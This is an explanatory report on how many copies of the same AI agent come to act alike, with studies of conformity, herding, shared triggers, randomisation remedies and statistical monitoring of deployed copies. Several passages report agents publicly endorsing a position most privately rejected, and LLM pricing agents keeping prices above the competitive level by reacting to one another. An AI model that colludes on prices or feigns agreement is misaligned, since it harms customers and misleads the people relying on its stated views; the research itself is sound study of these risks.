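### When a crowd overrides a preference

In real choices, the copies usually prefer one of the options. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions and added a preference h to the formula:

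P(m) = ½[tanh(b(m + h)) + 1]

In one test, 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B chose between gender self-identification and classification by biological sex. When the copies started evenly split, they consistently settled on self-identification. When 90% started with biological sex, nearly every run ended with biological sex. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, copies of the same model always returned to renewable energy.

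The formula shows when a large group can get stuck on the option its members like less. The majority against the preference can sustain itself as long as the curve tanh(b(m + h)) still meets the line m on that side. They last touch where the curve's slope is 1, at m² = 1 − 1/b, which gives the largest preference that a majority can hold down:

h = √(1 − 1/b) − atanh(√(1 − 1/b))/b

The last column below converts this h into how often a copy picks its favourite when the others are evenly split.

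| Pull b | Group's share on one option if copies have no preference | Strongest preference a majority can hold down |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 93% | 60% |
| 2 | 98% | 74% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 93% |

So at b = 3, copies that would choose A nine times in ten when the others are evenly split can stay on B for a long time if enough of them start there. Copies could get stuck this way for 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT. A temporary disturbance can also have a lasting effect. When the researchers added 35 agents with fixed opinions to a group of 50, the group switched sides, and it did not switch back after they removed those agents.

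To separate the pull from the preference, the tester shows a copy a majority for one option, then an equal majority for the other. Suppose the copy picks A in 90% of calls when A leads 60–40, and B in 55% when B leads by the same margin. Then b(0.2 + h) = atanh(0.8) = 1.10 and b(0.2 − h) = atanh(0.1) = 0.10, so the pull b is 3.0 and the preference h is 0.17. A tester who showed only majorities for A would have overestimated the pull. In some models the preference matters more than the pull. De Nobili (*Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026) placed copies of three small models on a grid where each saw only its neighbours, and found that they agreed mainly because of built-in preferences.

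### When some options are better than others

If the options differ in quality, a capable model can rely on its own judgement instead of the crowd's. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues tested this in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), using 13 models and 48 newly generated songs. Each agent had its own persona and musical taste. It picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend.

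For each model, 1,440 agents chose songs without seeing any recommendations. The researchers also ran 16 separate "worlds" of 720 agents each, in which every agent saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song. Eight of these worlds listed the songs in random order, and the other eight listed the most recommended first.

When agents could not see counts, two random halves of the population recommended almost the same songs equally often. When counts were visible, song popularity diverged between markets, even though they had the same model and songs. For all 13 models, when the list was sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did. Visible counts can therefore make the copies in one market more alike while making it harder to predict what they will agree on.

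Models that reason before answering followed the crowd less. When the list was sorted, the other models' recommendations moved 3.2 times as far from their independent recommendations as the reasoning models' did. GPT-5 was close to the human level, which comes from an experiment published in 2006 in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. In that experiment, later choices moved back towards the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 worlds, while the models showed no consistent correction. The comparison is rough because the people listened to real music and could sample as many songs as they liked.

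More capable models followed the majority more in the test with meaningless letters and less in the one with songs, probably because the majority's choice was the only information in the first test, whereas the lyrics gave the agents something else to go on. However, more capable models were no more resistant to social pressure in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), where groups of 20 agents discussed a social question. Four agents in each group supported a position that the other 16 privately disagreed with. Across eight models, 64% to 94% of the dissenters went along with that position in public.

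### Why testing one copy alone misses the outcome

A shared choice can spread even when each copy sees only some of the others' choices. Flint and colleagues used a naming game in which two randomly chosen agents meet and each says one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers only its last five meetings. They ran the game with four models and 11 pairs of words, usually with 24 agents.

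Testers learn little about where a group will end up by asking one copy for its first choice before it interacts with others. Some groups strengthened their members' initial preference, some favoured one word even though their members had started with no preference, and some settled on the word their members had initially favoured less. When the choice was between "her" and "his", copies of all four models had almost the same initial preferences, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

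A copy's first choice, made with an empty memory, doesn't show how it will react to later meetings. For example, it may abandon one word after a single failed match but the other only after three. That difference pushes every meeting slightly toward the word it keeps longer.

A few lucky early matches can outweigh this push in a small group, but the luck averages out in a large one. As Flint and colleagues increased the number of GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100%. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. However, large Llama groups never fully agreed on "old" or "young", or on "less" or "more". When Llama agents chose between "straight" and "gay", the group reversed the individual preference only when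 it had at least six agents.

This can be consistent with the finding that large groups of older models stop agreeing. Those agents had to read a list that grew with the group, while an agent in the naming game sees only a few past meetings, however large the population is.

Testing a single copy can still be enough if the tester asks it the right questions. Flint and colleagues recorded one copy's probabilities for every possible memory, then used them to run the large simulations without calling the model again.

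### Hundreds of agents, and users who copy success

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied games in which the option that is best for one agent hurts the group, unlike the naming game, where everyone benefits from agreement. Three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) wrote strategies under either a collective or a selfish instruction, then turned them into code. Groups of 4 to 256 of these programs played for 20 rounds, and each program received only the number of agents that had cooperated in the previous round.

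In the public goods game, each agent keeps one unit or contributes it to a pool, which is doubled and divided equally. If everyone contributes, each agent gets two units, and if nobody does, each keeps one. But an agent in a group of four gets back only half of what it contributes, and in a group of 64 only about 3%. In the second game, the group avoids a disaster if at least half of it contributes. In the third, agents harvest a shared resource that grows back only if they leave enough of it.

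Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could copy another user's model and instruction. Each user compared earnings with one other user, chosen at random, and was more likely to copy a user who had earned more. The probability of copying was 50% at equal earnings and at most 73%. The table shows the total payoff after 2,000 rounds of copying, on a scale from 0% (worst possible) to 100% (best possible).

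| Game | Payoff, groups of 4 | Payoff, groups of 64 | Users with the collective instruction, groups of 4 | The same, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Avoiding a disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In a mixed group, a selfish agent usually earns more than a cooperative one, so users copy the selfish one and everyone ends up poorer. Groups of four can avoid this because some happen to contain only cooperative agents, whose high earnings lead other users to copy them. Groups of 64 almost never contain only cooperative agents.

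The simulated users care only about earnings and can switch freely, so real populations may change more slowly or not at all. Varying how strongly earnings influenced the copying changed the figures, but larger groups remained riskier. The models also had different weaknesses. Gemini's strategies did well in the public goods game even when every agent was selfish, but with the shared resource, groups of 64 Gemini agents earned only half the possible payoff even when all had the collective instruction. Testers therefore have to repeat the test for each kind of game at realistic group sizes, and include the instructions users would be tempted to switch to.

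### What the network changes

Agents often see only the accounts they follow, and their choices then depend on how many contacts they have as well as the share that has acted. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) put 1,000 copies of the small model Mistral 7B on simulated social networks. Each copy decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of its contacts had shared it. Copies shared the post at most 1% of the time when 2 of 10 contacts had shared it, but 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had.

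A test that records only the share can therefore give a false alarm or miss a real danger. On networks with a few very well-connected agents, predictions based on the share alone were that three of the four posts would spread widely from a tiny start, but in the full simulations 6% to 15% of the agents had to share a post before it spread widely. For a post about gun rights on a sparse network, the same method predicted no sudden spread, but the post jumped from 1.6% of the agents to 73%. Predictions that used both numbers matched the simulations closely.

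Showing agents more of one another's choices can help or hurt, depending on the game. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small Qwen model play six games and varied how many of the others' past actions each copy could see. Seeing more tended to help or make no difference in games that rewarded agreement or shared discoveries. It tended to hurt in a version of the El Farol bar game and in two games where agents could gain by leaving others to contribute. In one of these, the group earned 23% less when all the copies could see one another's actions than when none could.

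Results also depended on which copies could see each other's choices. With the number of links held fixed, the worst arrangement in those three games was two tight clusters joined by a single link, which earned 13% to 33% less than the best arrangement. Hiding choices between clusters while leaving them visible within each cluster may therefore backfire. The evidence comes from one small model with 12 runs per set-up, and only one of the games involved crowding.

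### When separate deployments see one another

These experiments put the other agents' choices in the prompt, but most deployed copies never receive that information. An agent booking a restaurant can see which tables are free but not which agents took the others. Deployed copies learn about one another mainly through prices, rankings, download counts and reviews, which also reflect people's choices.

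The clearest exception is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Its members can see one another's posts and vote totals, and many also work elsewhere as personal assistants or coding agents, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted about 185,000 active agents. The top 10% of posts received nearly 97% of upvotes, according to research cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026). *MoltNet* (2026) found that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes and adopted the norms of the communities they joined.

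This is consistent with agents following the majority, but does not prove that they do. Some posts may simply be better, the site's ranking affects which posts agents see, and nobody knows how much of the activity comes from people. Agents also exchange messages there, so some of their agreement may come from persuasion.

The laboratory evidence has the opposite weakness, because it isolates the pull toward agreement but removes most reasons to resist it. As Öz (2026) notes in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, the agents choosing between meaningless letters had no correct answer to find, no reward and no consequences. The model traders in Hansen and Lee's experiment had their own information and could make a profit, and they rarely followed the crowd.

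A tester should first check the logs to see whether other agents' choices reach a deployed copy, and in what form. If they do, the test should keep the copy's usual task, data and tools and change only the displayed numbers. A shopping agent, for example, would see the same products with their sales counts swapped, and then with no counts. If the agent's choices follow the counts, the tester can measure how strongly the counts affect them and simulate larger groups.

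## Making copies act less alike

Once developers know what makes the copies act alike, they can change how each copy makes random choices, when it acts, what its prompt says, or which model it runs. The easiest remedy that has worked well in tests is to have ordinary code draw a new random number for each decision by each copy. Telling a model to be random works much less well. Adding a model from a second vendor helps with only some of the causes.

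### Random numbers from ordinary code

Language models almost always use a random number correctly if the task also gives them a target rate. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent its own random number in one version of their group task. In all 768 answers, agents from three models took part exactly when their number was below the target of one third.

Another test used an audit task, in which agents had to pick about 1% of customer requests at random for a human to check. Without a random number, GPT-6 Sol picked 17 of 1,008 requests, close to the target. But all 17 were among the 18 requests whose identifiers were in the lowest 1% of possible values, so a customer who could choose the identifier could avoid the check. When each request came with a random number, each of the four models tested picked all six requests whose number was below 1% and followed the number in at least 1,004 of 1,008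 cases, although the prompt did not explain what the number was for. Six requests are too few to establish how reliably the models would handle rare choices in real use.

Each copy needs its own number. If a cache or a badly seeded random number generator gives every copy the same one, copies that follow it faithfully will all act together. Code can also make the choice and pass the result to the copy. Ezaki and colleagues mention this option but did not test it.

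Chong and colleagues had less success with private random numbers in their game, where the less crowded side wins. They told each agent that it could use its number however it liked or ignore it. An agent using the number as a coin flip might choose side A whenever the number was below one half. The stronger model's choices fitted that rule in 58% of calls, against 50% by chance, so only about one choice in six depended on the number. The weaker model's choices fitted the rule in 52% of calls.

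The correlation between the stronger agents fell from 0.24 to 0.01 when there were two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 when there were six, but hardly changed when there were three. The six still did worse than the weaker agents, though the gap narrowed from 0.33 to 0.24 points per round. The 0.24-point gap comes from a single run.

The prompts probably explain most of the difference between the two studies. An agent given a target such as one third can turn a random number into a decision by acting whenever the number is below the target. Chong and colleagues gave no target, and they showed the agents the recent winning sides, which may have led them to look for a pattern instead. The studies also used different models. A developer can avoid the problem by writing the rule into the prompt, for example "choose A if the number is below 0.5", or by having code apply it.

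### Why more copies need more randomness

The right amount of randomness depends on how many copies there are. Suppose 1,000 copies need to use a service with room for 600. If each copy independently uses the service with a probability of 0.57, it overflows only about 3% of the time. With 2,000 copies, that probability has to be about 0.28 to keep the risk that low.

In the game studied by Chong and colleagues, the stronger agents win until their own pull, (2q − 1)f, exceeds the weaker agents' pull the other way, 2e(1 − f). A coin flip pulls in neither direction. If the stronger agents replace a share r of their choices with coin flips, their pull shrinks to (1 − r)(2q − 1)f, and they stay on the winning side as long as

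r > 1 − 2e(1 − f) / ((2q − 1)f)

As more agents use the stronger model, more favor one option and fewer favor the other, so each stronger agent has to flip the coin more often. The table uses the same scoring and values as before, e = 0.1 and q = 0.8.

| Share of agents on the stronger model | Choices each must leave to a coin | Most it can then win per round |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 67% | 0.20 |
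| 75% | 89% | 0.07 |
| 90% | 96% | 0.02 |

Randomising at a fixed rate delays the reversal but doesn't prevent it. If the stronger agents always flip a coin for half of their choices, they start to lose when they make up 40% of the population instead of 25%. When their share is high, they can avoid losses only by ignoring nearly all of the model's advice. A copy usually can't tell how many others there are, so the developer has to set the rate and update it. Chong and colleagues suggest that agents could instead randomise more after recent losses, but nobody has tested this in this game.

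### Spreading out a shared trigger

Some copies act together because they all respond at the same threshold. Germany had this problem with its solar panels, which feed the grid through devices called inverters. The grid runs at 50 hertz (cycles per second), and the frequency rises when power supply exceeds demand. Rules from 2005 and 2006 required small generators to switch off immediately at 50.2 hertz, according to Döring of the consulting firm Ecofys. Solar power was negligible at the time.

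By 2011, about 9 gigawatts of solar power could switch off at once if the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz in sunny weather, according to an Ecofys study. BMWi's *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from Germany's economics ministry, cites the study. The reserves of the connected European grid could make up for only 3 gigawatts. A modest surplus of power could therefore have turned into a large shortage, and perhaps a blackout, even with every inverter working as the rules required.

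Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Systemstabilitätsverordnung* (2012) required a retrofit. Preferably, the inverters would reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose. If an inverter could not do that, technicians gave it one of 16 cut-off values between 50.25 and 51.00 hertz. The grid operators had to spread the affected capacity in each control area evenly across these values. If all 9 gigawatts had received such cut-offs, each step of 0.05 hertz would have removed less than 0.6 gigawatts, well within the reserve.

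For low frequencies, the ordinance instead gave all these inverters the same cut-off, 47.5 hertz. A shared threshold can be safe if it is far enough from normal, and a moderate disturbance would not reach this one. The ministry later found that other plants, such as wind farms and small hydroelectric stations, had cut-offs too close to normal. Plants with a combined capacity of 27 gigawatts would have switched off at 49.5 hertz, and about 21,000 of them needed new settings.

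Changing the rule afterwards was expensive. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011) estimated that the solar retrofit would cost €65 million to €175 million, excluding some administrative costs. According to pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014), the work covered hundreds of thousands of installations and fell behind schedule because it involved grid operators, owners, installers and manufacturers. pv Europe's *Fact check no increased blackout risk when sun out* reports that the retrofit has since covered the pre-2012 systems above 10 kilowatts, although the ordinance exempted inverters that could not take any of the new settings.

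An AI developer can usually update every copy at once, which makes a retrofit much easier. But if the threshold is in the deployers' own instructions or risk limits, each deployer has to change it, much as in Germany. Timers and retries need similar treatment, and the wide random intervals Floyd and Jacobson recommended for routers would suit them.

### Risk limits that do not all sell at once

Kohli tested the same idea on the simulated savings agents, whose automatic risk limits made them sell on the same days. The table shows how each change affected the severe five-day fall that the agents caused when they managed 5% of the market.

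| Change | Severe fall | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers instead of one dominant one | No clear change | None measurable |
| Strong random noise in each agent's opinions | +12% | 11 times as much trading, at a cost to clients equivalent to 2.3 percentage points of return a year |
| Orders spread over five days | −24% | Lower trading costs |
| Different risk limits for different agents | −52% | None measurable |
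| A cap on the agents' trading once their combined orders are large | −35% | The cap applies on 15% of days |
| The last three together | −63% | The cap applies on 0.7% of days |

The noise backfired because it changed the agents' opinions about individual shares but not the risk limits. A random draw helps only if it affects the choice that causes the crowding.

The best remedy also depends on the type of risk limit. When all the agents cut their holdings in response to high volatility, giving them different limits reduced the severe fall by 65%, while spreading out their orders reduced it by 19%. Every agent sees the same volatility, and slower selling does little to change it. When all the agents sold after large losses, spreading out their orders reduced the fall by 34%. Different limits made no clear difference, because clients with different portfolios already reach their limits at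 different times.

In the replay of the 2020 crash, the three remedies together cut the extra fall caused by the agents from 8.6 percentage points to 2.5, though the second figure has a margin of error of 2.6. The reduction in severe falls was more stable, ranging from 59% to 70% across 14 alternative sets of assumptions.

But the model has no traders who sell ahead of the agents, as some did ahead of the portfolio insurers in 1987. Agents that spread their orders over five days might give other traders time to do this, so slower selling is less certain to help than varied limits are. The cap would also be hard to apply, because it depends on the combined orders of all platforms, which no single firm sees.

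### What instructions achieve

Telling copies to act independently helps only partly. Ezaki and colleagues added a sentence to the group task that told each agent to take part with a probability of one third, at random and independently of the others. When the agents shared an identifier, 61% of GPT-6 Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous, compared with the 18% and 40% expected from independent choices. When the prompt had no identifier, GPT-6 Sol took part 3% of the time and Gemini never did, instead of the requested one third.

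Forbidding the models to use the identifier worked no better. In the audit task, the researchers told the agents not to base their selection on the request ID or any other field. This removed their only source of variation without providing another, and all four models stopped picking requests, with none in 96 answers each.

Personas are easy to add but have a modest effect. Ballestero and colleagues built 50 personas from the age, gender, job, ethnicity and education of real participants. When the task was to give different answers, copies with different personas still did worse than people. Personas did not improve the performance of pairs of different models on that task, and they made those pairs worse at giving matching answers.

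Having each copy pick at random from its own list of up to 100 answers works better, and brought agreement down to 12%. When only one copy did this and the other just tried to be different, they agreed 4% of the time, as rarely as two people do. A single user can benefit even if others don't use the method. Two copies that picked evenly from the same 100 answers would agree only 1% of the time, so the models' picks were not really random. Having code pick from the list would fix that.

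### Changing the model or its settings

The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Ballestero and colleagues ran ten models at the highest and lowest temperatures each allowed. Copies agreed less at high temperature and more at low temperature in every task, including the one that rewarded matching. Even at the highest setting, the copies were worse than people at giving different answers. The researchers excluded three other models whose text became unintelligible at extreme temperatures.

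Raising the temperature may do even less for models that reason before they answer. In experiments by Ezaki and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol usually repeated its earlier choice even at a temperature of 1.0, which allows wording to vary considerably. A copy can word its reasoning differently each time and still apply the same rule to the same identifier.

Using different models breaks the symmetry more effectively. In tests by Ballestero and colleagues, pairs of different models were much better than copies at giving different answers, but when matching was rewarded they agreed only 52% of the time, compared with 72% for copies. Using different vendors also helps when one of them fails, as the false-information test in Kohli's simulation showed, but it doesn't help much against mistakes that most models share.

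A firm that trains its own models could try to make them fail on different cases. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study when this is possible for models that sort cases into two classes, such as "offer a loan" and "refuse". If a mistake comes from randomness in training, retraining on the same data with new random seeds makes it less likely that all the models share the mistake. If the mistake comes from the data, new seeds do little, and the firm needs more independent data.

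Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group, and several models learn from the same 1,000 examples. The probability that none of the examples comes from that group is 37% (0.999 to the power 1,000). If none does, all the models may reject the group's members. With 5,000 examples, the probability falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no training method can avoid this need for more data. Their theory does not cover large language models, but those models learn from heavily overlapping text, so changing the random seed alone probably wouldn't remove many of their shared mistakes.

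### Lowering prices set by agents

Pricing agents need different remedies, because customers pay too much whether or not the sellers charge exactly the same price. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested three remedies with DeepSeek-V3.1 in the two-seller market of Fish and colleagues. The agents received one of the two sets of instructions from the Fish study, and only the second set mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

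| What Garra changed | Price index, first instructions | Price index, second instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| The prompt warns that the market is monitored | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| A hidden penalty reduces the profit of sellers with high prices | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| A third seller charges random prices | −0.37 | −0.57 |

With the first instructions, prices were above the competitive level (an index of 0) in all seven runs without a remedy, in six with the warning, in three with the penalty and in none with the third seller.

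The hidden penalty grew the longer a seller charged more than the competitive price. The agents saw only their reduced profits, and their notes contained no clear sign that they had noticed a penalty. The method would be hard to use in a real market because the regulator would have to know the competitive price.

The third seller's prices varied around 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Adding any seller increases competition, so Garra used a lower competitive price of 1.38 in that row. The agents charged even less, about 1.33 with the first instructions and 1.29 with the second. Garra does not consider this ideal, since it may reflect excessive pressure on the sellers.

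In the table, switching to the second instructions lowered prices more than the warning or the penalty did. That change costs nothing, but it may not work for other models, since GPT-4 agents with the same instructions still charged well above the competitive price in the original experiment. The table covers only one model, with seven runs per cell, so the smaller differences could also be due to chance.

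In tests by Bichler and colleagues, hiding rivals' prices and replacing the list of past rounds with a summary had a large effect on Gemini. A developer could make both changes without a regulator, but sellers earn more when prices are high, so they have little reason to adopt any of these remedies voluntarily.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Why the copies act together | What to change | What to watch for |
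|---|---|---|
| They compete for limited places and have no way to divide them | Give each copy a private random draw and a rule for using it | The right probability changes with the number of copies |
| They base a choice on a shared identifier or date | The same; an instruction to be random is not enough | The draw itself must not be shared |
| Their timers or retries coincide | Draw each interval at random from a wide range | Copies that restart together |
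| They all react at one threshold | Make the response gradual, spread the thresholds or move them out of reach | Deployers may have set the threshold themselves |
| Each of them sells a large amount at once | Spread the orders over several days and cap the total | Other traders may sell first |
| One provider's model is faulty | Use several providers | No protection against false news that reaches them all |
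| They misjudge the same cases | Use models trained on independent data | A new random seed may change little |
| They keep prices high by reacting to each other | Change the instructions, or what the agents see and earn | Sellers have little reason to do it |

### Choices that copies should keep making alike

These remedies should apply only to choices where acting alike causes harm. Copies that have to settle on the same file format or meeting place do better with the same model, a low temperature and no personas.

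Some systems need a shared random number. Engineers who trace requests through several programs often record only a small sample. If three programs each recorded 1% of requests independently, they would capture the full path of only one request in a million. With a shared random number, all three can record the same 1%. Websites that test two versions of a page also have to show a returning visitor the same version each time, so their software calculates the assignment from the visitor's identifier and a value specific to that experiment.

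An agent may need to make some choices in agreement with other copies and others independently. For example, all copies may need to record the same requests, while each chooses a server independently. The agent needs a shared number for the first kind of choice and a private number for the second, and the developer should specify which to use for each choice.

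## Monitoring copies once they are deployed

Tests before release cannot cover everything that copies will meet later. The number of copies grows, deployers rewrite instructions, and dates or identifiers pass thresholds that nobody tested, so someone has to keep monitoring what the copies do together. This is hard mainly because each party has only part of the information needed.

### Who can see what

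Suppose 400 people use copies of the same shopping agent. Most of the copies try to buy from one online shop in the same minute, and the shop's website fails.

| Party | What it sees | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| A user | One deployment and its result | The other 399 |
| The agent's developer | Many conversations and the requests that copies send | Stock, queues and prices elsewhere, and other developers' agents |
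| The shop, or any platform or exchange | Every request and its effect | Which model sent it |
| An authority | Surveys, reports and complaints, often months later | Most individual actions |

The user will probably blame the failed purchase on bad luck. The developer could discover that the copies acted together, but each conversation looks normal on its own, and contracts may prevent the developer from reading business customers' data. If the model is open-weight, other companies can run it on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor it. The shop notices the surge, but a popular product would cause one too.

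Waymo was unusually well placed to monitor its cars because it ran both the cars and the queue that received their requests. When copies work for competing firms, nobody can observe all of them this way. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, applies this to trading. Breeden argues that authorities can no longer ask only whether each firm uses its models well, and must ask "whether the system can also observe and contain their resulting behaviours".

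### The spread of the total

The most useful statistic is the variance of the total. An analyst divides time into windows, such as minutes for a queue or days for a market, and records the share of deployments that act in each one. If N deployments each act with probability p, independently of one another, the variance of that share is p(1 − p)/N. The analyst compares this with the variance actually measured:

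V = measured variance / [p(1 − p)/N]

The variance formula used for screening implies that V is about 1 if the deployments are independent, and 1 + (N − 1)r if their pairwise correlation is r.

Suppose 400 deployments each act in 30% of windows. If they are independent, the share acting in a given window has a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7/400), or 2.3 percentage points, and stays between 25% and 35% in about 97% of windows. If the correlation between each pair of deployments is 0.05, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 399 × 0.05 = 20.95. The standard deviation rises to 10.5 points, and the share is below 20% or above 40% in about a third of windows.

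Any two of these deployments make the same choice in 60.1% of windows, compared with 58% if they were independent. Detecting that difference reliably by comparing two deployments would take thousands of windows, but the total across all deployments reveals it within a few dozen.

A platform often doesn't know how many deployments there are, but it can still use a version of this test by comparing the variance of the number of requests per window with the average. If the senders are independent and each makes at most one request per window, the variance can't exceed the average. In the example, the average is 120 requests. The variance is 84 if the deployments are independent and about 1,760 at a correlation of 0.05.

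The time windows must be short enough to reveal harmful bursts. An hourly count is the same whether 120 copies send their requests in the same second or spread them over the hour. If deployments act at different rates, the analyst should calculate p(1 − p) for each one and average the results. Using a single overall p overstates the spread expected from independent choices and can hide a weak correlation between copies.

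### When to raise an alarm

V varies by chance, so the analyst needs a limit. With 30 windows, independent deployments produce a V above 2 about once in 1,000 tries. A correlation of 0.005 among 400 deployments gives a V of about 3 on average, and V would exceed 2 roughly nine times in ten. These figures assume that the windows are unrelated to one another and that the totals roughly follow a bell curve.

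A real link between copies can be harmless, so a second limit should be based on the capacity of the resource they share. Suppose a service can cope until 45% of the deployments act at once, and its operator accepts an overload in one window in 1,000. The standard deviation of that share then has to stay below about 4.9 percentage points, so V can be at most 4.5 and the correlation at most 0.009. At a correlation of 0.05, the service would overload in about one window in 13. If V is between 2 and 4.5, the analyst should look for the cause. If it is above 4.5, the operator needs more capacity or copies that are less alike.

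Measuring V takes many windows, which is too slow to catch an event like the 2010 flash crash, when prices fell for only a few minutes. A second alarm can track the current share. If deployments were independent, the share would reach 40% in fewer than one window in 10,000, and an alarm set at that level still leaves five points of spare capacity.

The right limit also depends on the consequences of false alarms and missed problems. If an investigation costs €1,000 and an overload it would prevent costs €50,000, investigating is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real problem is above 2%. Missed problems can do far more harm, as when a stalled robotaxi delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. But a low limit produces many false alarms if the analyst watches many totals. Checking 200 totals a day, each with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, gives a false alarm about every five days.

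Monitoring is most likely to miss coordination that has a rare trigger. If the copies act together in only one window in 100, there is a 74% chance that 30 windows will include no such event. The analyst would need about 300 windows for a 95% chance of seeing one. Finding no coordination in the monitoring data therefore doesn't replace a stress test with the triggers that the deployers fear most.

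### Busy hours and common news

Independent agents also become more or less active together when their circumstances change. Suppose the 400 deployments act 20% of the time at night and 40% of the time during the day, and are otherwise independent. V is then 20, about what a constant rate and a correlation of 0.05 would produce. Comparing each window with the same hour in earlier weeks removes this false alarm. The service still has to handle the daytime load, but making the copies less alike would not reduce it.

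News is harder to allow for because it doesn't follow a timetable. The analyst can compare the copies with people or other models that received the same news. If a bad announcement leads 55% of the copies to sell, along with 54% of agents on other models and 45% of people, the copies are behaving much like the other agents. Switching to another vendor would then change little, although AI agents as a group are selling more than people are.

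The comparison group has to come from outside the copies, just as Jo and colleagues needed other companies' models to detect the similarity among OpenAI's models. An analyst who judges the importance of the news by how many copies reacted will mistake any shared overreaction for a sensible response to important news.

People are becoming a less independent comparison group. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors in which 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions. If people in the comparison group consult the same model that the copies run on, the difference between the two groups will understate the model's effect.

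### Updates and outages as experiments

An analyst can use a model update to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the news, because the developer controls which deployments receive the update and when. For example, the developer could give the new version to 200 of the 400 deployments, chosen at random, and leave the other 200 on the old one. In each window, the analyst subtracts one group's share from the other's, which removes the effect of news that affects both groups equally.

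If common news is the only link, the difference between the two groups' shares has a standard deviation of at most about 4.6 percentage points. If each version instead has its own habits, with a correlation of 0.05 within each group and none between the groups, the standard deviation is 15.2 points. A small difference does not rule out the model as a cause, because the old and new versions may share the same habit. Both groups must also use the same service or market, because otherwise local events could explain the difference.

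Outages allow a similar comparison without the developer's cooperation, but the two studies of ChatGPT outages drew nearly opposite conclusions from similar changes in trading. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) cites outage research as an early example of a method authorities could use. The board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, also suggests studying how markets react when a firm introduces a new trading algorithm. It warns that authorities often don't know who uses AI, which makes cause and effect hard to establish. A developer that staggers its updates at random would avoid much of that problem if it told whoever has the market data which group of copies it updated on each date.

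### Screens for suspicious prices

Copies that set prices need a different monitor, because the harm they do can make prices unusually steady. Competition authorities and market regulators already use statistical tests, called screens, to pick out suspicious markets for a closer look. One common type measures how far apart bids or prices are, because bidders who have agreed in advance who should win often submit bids that are unusually close together. The standard deviation of bids of 100, 108 and 115 is 7% of their average, compared with only 1% for bids of 100, 101 and 102. Another type, the structural-break screen, tests for a date when the usual pattern of prices changed without a matching change in costs.

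*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews how authorities use such tests. Electricity regulators routinely check for compressed prices and for generators that withhold capacity together. In public procurement, authorities increasingly use machine learning to look for suspicious bid patterns, such as firms taking turns to win. Some of these programs also work in countries other than the one their training data came from, and newer ones can detect a cartel when only some of the bidders belong to it. Researchers have also proposed searching firms' public statements for signals to competitors.

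The screens would probably detect some pricing agents. In the experiments by Bichler and colleagues, most agents that kept prices high settled on one price, while those that competed kept adjusting theirs. But sellers with the same costs may also charge the same low price because competition is fierce, and using copies of one agent makes identical prices more likely in both cases. An authority should therefore compare prices with costs and check whether any change in pricing patterns occurred when sellers adopted the agent.

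Investigators can use a screen only to decide where to look. In an ordinary cartel case they then search for messages or meetings, but copies that keep prices high by reacting to each other leave no such evidence. Investigators would instead have to test the agents' behaviour, for example by forcing one agent to cut its price in a simulation. That requires access to the complete agent, including its instructions and data.

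### Adding up trades that firms can't share

The variance monitor needs a total across every firm whose copies affect the same market, but firms can't show one another their clients' trades. Kohli proposes a workaround that relies on the monitor needing only sums.

1. Each firm rescales every client's daily net trade so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It also limits extreme values, then adds up the results.
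2. The firms combine their sums by secure aggregation, a method that reveals the overall total but not the individual contributions.
3. The system adds random noise to the total, so that nobody can work out from the published figure whether a particular client traded.

Secure aggregation can use random numbers that cancel out. Suppose firms A, B and C have sums of 12, −5 and 8. Each pair of firms agrees on a secret random number, which one firm adds and the other subtracts. With secret numbers of 40 for A and B, 17 for A and C, and 23 for B and C, firm A reports 12 + 40 + 17 = 69, B reports −5 − 40 + 23 = −22, and C reports 8 − 17 − 23 = −32. The reports look meaningless, but they add up to 15, the correct total.

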